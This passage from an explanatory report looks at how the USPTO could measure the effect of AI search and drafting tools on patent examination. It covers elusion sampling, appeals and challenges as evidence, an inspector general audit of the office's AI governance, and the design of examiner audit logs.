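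A sample with no relevant documents could also mislead the office. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) explains how lawyers sometimes use elusion as an "accept-on-zero" test. They set the highest share of relevant documents they will tolerate in the discarded set, calculate the sample size, and accept the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. A search that missed D2 would almost always pass. If D2 and one other document were the only relevant ones and the search had found the other, elusion would be one in a million, but recall would be 50%.

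Elusion sampling, which samples only the discarded documents, can overstate recall even in litigation. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a 2024 comparison by Grossman and four colleagues on 169,000 documents. In one instance, elusion sampling alone gave a recall estimate of 94%, while a method that also sampled other documents gave 65%. In another, the estimates were 91% and 55%.

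A patent office could improve its chances of finding a missed document by sampling where one is most likely to be, such as the next 200 search results or unread documents with the same classification code. If one in 200 of those mattered, reading a few hundred would be worthwhile as an occasional audit. The audit would not show whether the examiner had missed anything in the rest of the collection, such as an old document with the wrong code.

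### Appeals, invalid patents and other offices

An office could also wait to see which decisions turn out to be wrong. This has the advantage of using real cases in which someone had a reason to look for mistakes, but the results arrive late. An application takes 27.9 months on average, by Squires's figure, so the office may have replaced the model before it learns the first outcomes. Challenges to granted patents can come many years later.

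Appealed rejections and challenged patents are also unrepresentative of examiners' decisions. Applicants appeal against rejections, never against allowances, and mainly when the patent is worth the cost. Many would rather narrow the claim, even if the rejection was wrong. Challengers pick patents that block their plans, and they need to have found good prior art. The share of challenged patents that prove invalid therefore can't be assumed to hold for all patents.

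Changes in procedure can also alter how many patents are found invalid and how often challenges succeed. According to IPWatchdog's *A Seismic Shift at the USPTO* (2025), Squires, the office's director, wrote in October 2025 that he was concerned about the high rate at which challenges succeeded. He announced that he, not the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, would decide which ones could proceed. Suppose the board would have heard 20 challenges and found ten patents invalid. If the director turned away half of the challenges at random, the number of patents found invalid would fall to about five without an improvement in examination. If he turned away the weakest challenges, the success rate of the rest would rise. The office would need to count the challenges it declined before using either figure to judge an AI tool.

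Comparing decisions across patent offices gives earlier results. If the EPO refuses a claim because of a document that the USPTO didn't cite when it allowed the same claim, the USPTO has a specific case to investigate. However, the claims at the two offices often differ by the time of the decision, and the offices also apply different law, for instance on an inventor's own earlier disclosure. Agreement between the offices is even weaker evidence, because one examiner may have read the other office's search report, or both offices may use tools that miss the same documents.

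Outcomes are most useful for finding cases to study. To compare two ways of using a tool fairly, an office could randomly assign each application to one of them and follow both groups for years. Delays and selective challenges would still leave many errors undiscovered, but they should affect both groups in much the same way if challengers respond similarly to the patents in each.

### What the inspector general found

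When the USPTO introduced its AI search tool, it had not set up even simpler measures of the tool's effect on searches. *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an April 2025 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the agency tracked how many examiners used the tool, but not whether it improved or expanded their searches. One official told the auditors that the agency had broadly defined success as releasing the tool. By July 2024, the USPTO had spent about $71.5 million on the search tool.

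The auditors found a similar gap in the plans for the classification tool. One target required that examiners dispute "less than X%" of certain classifications, but nobody had replaced the X with a number. The office also had no plan for risks specific to AI. It relied on its usual software approval process, which focuses on cybersecurity and privacy and would not detect an examiner accepting a false claim mapping.

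In the auditors' survey, the share of users who were satisfied was 36% for Similarity Search and 40% for More Like This Document. Only 1,822 of 8,805 examiners responded, so these figures may not represent the rest.

The USPTO defended its AI practices as among the most robust in the federal government but accepted all five recommendations. It replied that the search tool had included measures of how examiners used it to reach decisions. It had also considered comparing automatic classification side by side with contractors' work. This kind of test could be adapted to search.

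The office and the inspector general give different accounts of whether the work is finished. In September 2025, Commerce Department OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) listed all five recommendations as unimplemented. In its April 2026 budget submission, USPTO (2026) marked all five as complete. It reported that it had set measurable objectives for both tools by the end of 2025, entered AI risks in its risk register and given each risk an owner. But Commerce Department OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers the period to the end of March, still lists two recommendations as unimplemented, those calling for measurable objectives for the two tools and earlier consultation with their users. The inspector general may not have accepted the office's evidence yet.

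The USPTO's submission does not state the new objectives, which matters more than whether they are officially complete. The office made Similarity Search compulsory in July 2025, months before the date it gives for setting the objectives. Since then, the number of examiners using the tool has measured only compliance. An objective such as "more foreign documents cited" would be measurable, but an examiner could meet it by citing whatever the tool listed first.

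The office's ordinary quality reviews cannot show whether the examiner is really deciding in their current form, because neither the independent reviews nor those by supervisors were designed to compare an examiner's view before and after AI advice. Both have also been criticised on other grounds. In a second audit, published in August 2025, the Commerce Department OIG examined independent reviews of continuing applications from fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The auditors found that the office did not consistently use the results to improve examination and left some errors out of its annual performance reports. GAO had already criticised the supervisors' reviews.

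### The log an auditor would need

An auditor investigating the lamp patent would need a record of what the tool produced, what the examiner did, and in what order.

| Record | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and date of the database | Whether a repeated search is a fair reconstruction |
| Examiner's queries and provisional view, with times | Whether the examiner tried "luminaire" before seeing the list |
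| The tool's full list and unedited draft | Whether the tool retrieved D2, and what the draft stated about D1 |
| Documents and passages the examiner opened | Whether the paragraph about the button was ever on the screen |
| Examiner's changes, with brief reasons | Which suggestions the examiner rejected, and why |
| Applicant's reply and any appeal or challenge | Which accepted suggestions turned out to be wrong |

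The USPTO already keeps Similarity Search queries and results. The most valuable records to add would be the examiner's provisional view and, once drafting tools arrive, the unedited draft.

Records of which documents an examiner opened help somewhat, although an examiner can open a document without reading it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, though the association was fairly small. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Asking examiners how much they trust the tool would not adequately replace these records, because participants' answers to such questions explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI.

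The office would also have to keep the log long enough. The federal minimum for IT logs, which the USPTO adopted in 2024 after a different audit, is two years and six months, but a patent can last 20 years. If the office kept examination logs only for the minimum period and a challenger found D2 eight years after the examination, no one could check the log to learn why the examiner had missed it.

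Examiners have good reason to object to such a log. A record that shows whether they opened D1 also shows how long they spent on it, when they took a break and how they compare with colleagues. Managers could use the data to tighten existing output targets, or to blame an examiner for a mistake that the tool and the time limit made likely. USPTO examiners also have less protection than before, because the agency ended union representation for its patent staff on 29 August 2025, according to Wolf Greenfield.

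Surveillance would also make the evidence less reliable. Examiners who knew that their supervisor counted opened documents could open every one without reading it. If the office penalised changes of mind, examiners could keep their provisional view vague until they saw the tool's answer. Patent owners and challengers might try to obtain the logs for use in court, which would give examiners another reason to write as little as possible.

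The office could reduce these problems by separating audits from appraisals. A team outside the examiner's chain of command could hold the logs, replace names with codes, and report results only for groups, tools and screen designs. Examiners could see their own results privately and use them for practice. The office could then no longer discipline someone who approved everything unread, which some managers would find unacceptable. It could make an exception for extreme results, such as catching none of 20 planted errors. For other examiners, the office would lose little, because an interval of 51% to 91% is too wide to judge one person by.
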